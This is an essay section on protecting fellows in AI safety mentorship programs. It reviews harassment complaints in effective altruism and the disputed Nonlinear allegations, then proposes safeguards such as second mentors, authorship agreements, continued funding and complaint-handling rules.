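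Julia Wise, who was responsible for community well-being at the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledged that harassment had occurred. She had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. But she questioned how anyone could distinguish a problem with the effective altruism movement from a problem with the Bay Area or society in general. Some effective altruists likewise objected that several of the incidents had little to do with the movement. This is a reasonable objection to blaming the movement, since nobody knows how its rate of misconduct compares with that of others. The objection matters less to a program whose fellows may live in the same houses and go to the same parties.

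Some people also treated complaints as a distraction from more important work. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, a forum post quoting a 2023 Bloomberg article, recounts that when a woman asked her peers about stories of misconduct by male leaders, they dismissed the misconduct as minor character flaws compared with the threat from AI. A mentor working on an urgent problem could use the same excuse for overworking or neglecting mentees.

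### The dispute over Nonlinear

In 2022, two people worked for Nonlinear, an AI safety incubator, while living and traveling with the people who ran it. Ben Pace's *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (September 2023) describes their allegations. They said they received about $1,000 a month in cash, with rent, food and travel covered, and had become isolated and financially dependent on their employers. One drove without a license for a month or two, mostly on errands. Both feared retaliation if they spoke out. Several remote interns also told Pace they regretted working unpaid.

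Pace had interviewed 10 to 15 people and spoken with Nonlinear's leaders for about three hours. He warned readers that he had looked for negative information, not a balanced picture. He thought it 85 percent likely that the two had better reason to fear retaliation than staff at any comparable organization.

Nonlinear replied in December with a long rebuttal and an appendix of about 200 pages. It said it had a written contract with one of the two and recordings of her job interviews, and that the $1,000 came on top of benefits that made up most of a $70,000 package. It also said the other had spent about half her time there living apart from the group.

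*Effective Aspersions*, an outsider's critique from the same month, concluded that Nonlinear's documents contradicted several of Pace's claims. It is most convincing when it criticizes Pace's process. Pace had spent about six months investigating, but Nonlinear learned of the planned article less than a week before publication. Nonlinear asked for a week to gather evidence, and Pace refused. It later threatened to sue for defamation unless he waited. One of Pace's colleagues regarded the threat as intimidation and a reason to publish at once.

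Both sides agree that one of Nonlinear's founders sent a former employee messages warning that her career could suffer. Pace read the messages as a veiled threat against someone describing a bad experience. Nonlinear describes them as a warning to someone who was spreading falsehoods, and argues that correcting the record is not retaliation.

It is still unclear whether the benefits were worth what Nonlinear claimed and how free the two felt to refuse requests or live elsewhere. No independent body appears to have examined both sides' evidence. The documents are good evidence of contracts and payments, but not of how much pressure people felt in a house they shared with their employers. In a comment on Pace's post, one former employee wrote that her main complaint was constant obstacles and having to negotiate for basic things, such as a ride to another city for a medical errand, rather than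 the contract or the salary.

### A withheld reference

In this invented case, a fellow runs nearly all the experiments for a paper and writes the first draft. In week 7 of 12, a more senior researcher joins and fixes a serious flaw in the analysis. In week 11, the mentor makes the senior researcher, who is also the mentor's housemate, first author. The fellow objects, and the mentor stops replying. The fellow's MATS-style extension funding depends on an endorsement due in eight days. When a company asks for a reference for the fellow, the mentor declines to comment.

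The mentor may be punishing the fellow or may honestly think the work was weak. Without safeguards, nobody can tell which, and the fellow probably loses both the job and the extension.

The first safeguard is a page of written expectations in week 1. The chair of the National Academies' mentorship committee listed clearly stated expectations among the main components of good mentoring, according to FASEB's *NASEM Issues Report on Effective Mentorship in STEMM*. The page could commit mentors to describing a fellow's work to any employer within ten days of being asked, even after a disagreement. The mentor in this case would then have to respond, though the letter could still be unenthusiastic.

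An authorship agreement would name the likely first author and require a new discussion whenever someone joins the project. The argument would then have happened in week 7, when the fellow could still have suggested sharing first authorship or fixing the flaw with the newcomer's advice. The agreement should also name someone outside the project to settle disputes the collaborators can't resolve.

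A second mentor who had read the work in weeks 4, 8 and 11 could write the endorsement and the reference, so the fellow wouldn't depend on one mentor for them. The National Academies recommend mentoring networks or advising by committee partly for this reason. Second mentors would need three hours per fellow, or 360 hours for 120 fellows, which is enough time to mentor 15 more fellows for 24 hours each. But this arrangement would protect the fellow without anyone having to prove misconduct.

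The fellow also needs someone to talk to who has no part in evaluation. In summer 2023, MATS had a community manager fellows could talk to about conflicts with a mentor, and it kept this role separate from evaluation so that people would ask for help. It still had staff responsible for community health in 2025. Such a person could help the fellow decide whether to complain. They should have no close ties to either side, unlike the mediator in TIME's report, and should explain the limits of confidentiality before the fellow tells them anything. The *Collegiality Statement* of MATH+, a mathematics research center in Berlin, allows anonymous reports but warns that law or policy may require staff to contact the authorities.

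Rules on relationships should cover friends and housemates as well as romantic partners. MATS asked a mentor who knew an applicant to follow a more formal scoring process. The mentor found it "kind of a pain" and saw little benefit, but the process mainly protects the other applicants. Under such a rule, the mentor in the invented case would have had to let someone else decide between the fellow and the housemate. Programs should also ban romantic relationships between mentors and their current fellows, since a fellow who wants a reference may not feel free to refuse.

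If the fellow complains formally, the reviewers should look first at what the mentor wrote before the dispute. A rating of 8 out of 10 in week 6 with no problems recorded later would make retaliation more likely, while serious doubts noted in week 5 would make the refusal look more honest. Under the *Collegiality Statement* of MSRI, a mathematics research institute in Berkeley now called SLMath, a committee decides what to do and staff tell both parties the outcome. For the institute's summer session, the committee includes an ombudsperson.

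Such an inquiry could easily take longer than eight days, so the program should keep paying the fellow and let them work under the second mentor until it ends. Four extra weeks at MATS's summer 2026 rate would cost $5,000. The National Academies also recommend finding ways to give research funding to trainees as well as to the professors they work for. If a program can adopt only two of these safeguards, it should choose the second mentor and the continued funding, because they reduce the mentor's power even when the fellow is too afraid to complain. Training for mentors is a weaker choice, since research has not shown that harassment training prevents harassment.

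### Warnings, confidentiality and fairness

Friends often warn one another about a mentor instead of complaining. This can protect people quickly, but newcomers without friends in the field may never hear the warning. Before his investigation, Pace had received vague reports about Nonlinear's founders and let them visit his office anyway, because he thought anyone could abuse a system that banned people on such evidence. CEA had also heard complaints, which the former employees had asked it not to pass on, and it stopped inviting Nonlinear to present at conferences. According to *Effective Aspersions*, this meant Nonlinear was losing opportunities because of accusations it had little chance to answer.

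Secrecy also has drawbacks. The National Academies found that confidential investigations and settlements can hide repeat offenders, and that fear of a lawsuit may keep colleagues from warning a new employer. Wise preferred to restrict people's participation privately, which limits the harm to an accused person who may be innocent. But this doesn't protect people at events and organizations that don't know about the restrictions.

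As a compromise, the confidential contact could record complaints and restrict a mentor only when a second fellow complains independently. For a rough estimate of the benefits and drawbacks, suppose 5 of 100 mentors each mistreat one fellow in each of four cohorts, and 20 percent of those fellows complain. The other 95 mentors each have a 1 percent chance per cohort of receiving a mistaken or false complaint. Suppose also that a more trusted contact would make every kind of complaint 2.5 times as likely.

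| Rule | Complaints | Abusive mentors restricted (of 5) | Innocent mentors restricted (of 95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict after one complaint | Rare | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Restrict after two | Rare | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Restrict after one | 2.5 times as common | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| Restrict after two | 2.5 times as common | 3.4 | 0.3 |

Waiting for a second complaint before acting works badly when few people complain, but fairly well once fellows trust the contact. It also means that a second fellow has to suffer first, so the contact should offer to look into the first complaint straight away, and should never wait when the allegation is of assault or a threat. Rumor makes the rule less reliable, because the two complaints are no longer independent if hearing about the first prompted the second.

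People will complain only if they expect the program to protect their identity. Ben Millwood, commenting on the Nonlinear dispute, argued against naming the former employees because future whistleblowers would remember only that the employees had been exposed. But a mentor can't answer a charge without knowing roughly what happened and when, and those details will often reveal who complained. The contact should tell the fellow this and get their agreement before going to the mentor.

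The National Academies excluded fair procedures for judging complaints from their study. At a minimum, the mentor should see the specific allegations and have time to produce evidence before anyone judges the complaint or publishes it. A week's wait would have been short compared with Pace's six months of investigation. The usual argument against waiting is that the accused may use the time to retaliate, so the program should secure the fellow's funding, housing and an alternative reference before it contacts the mentor.
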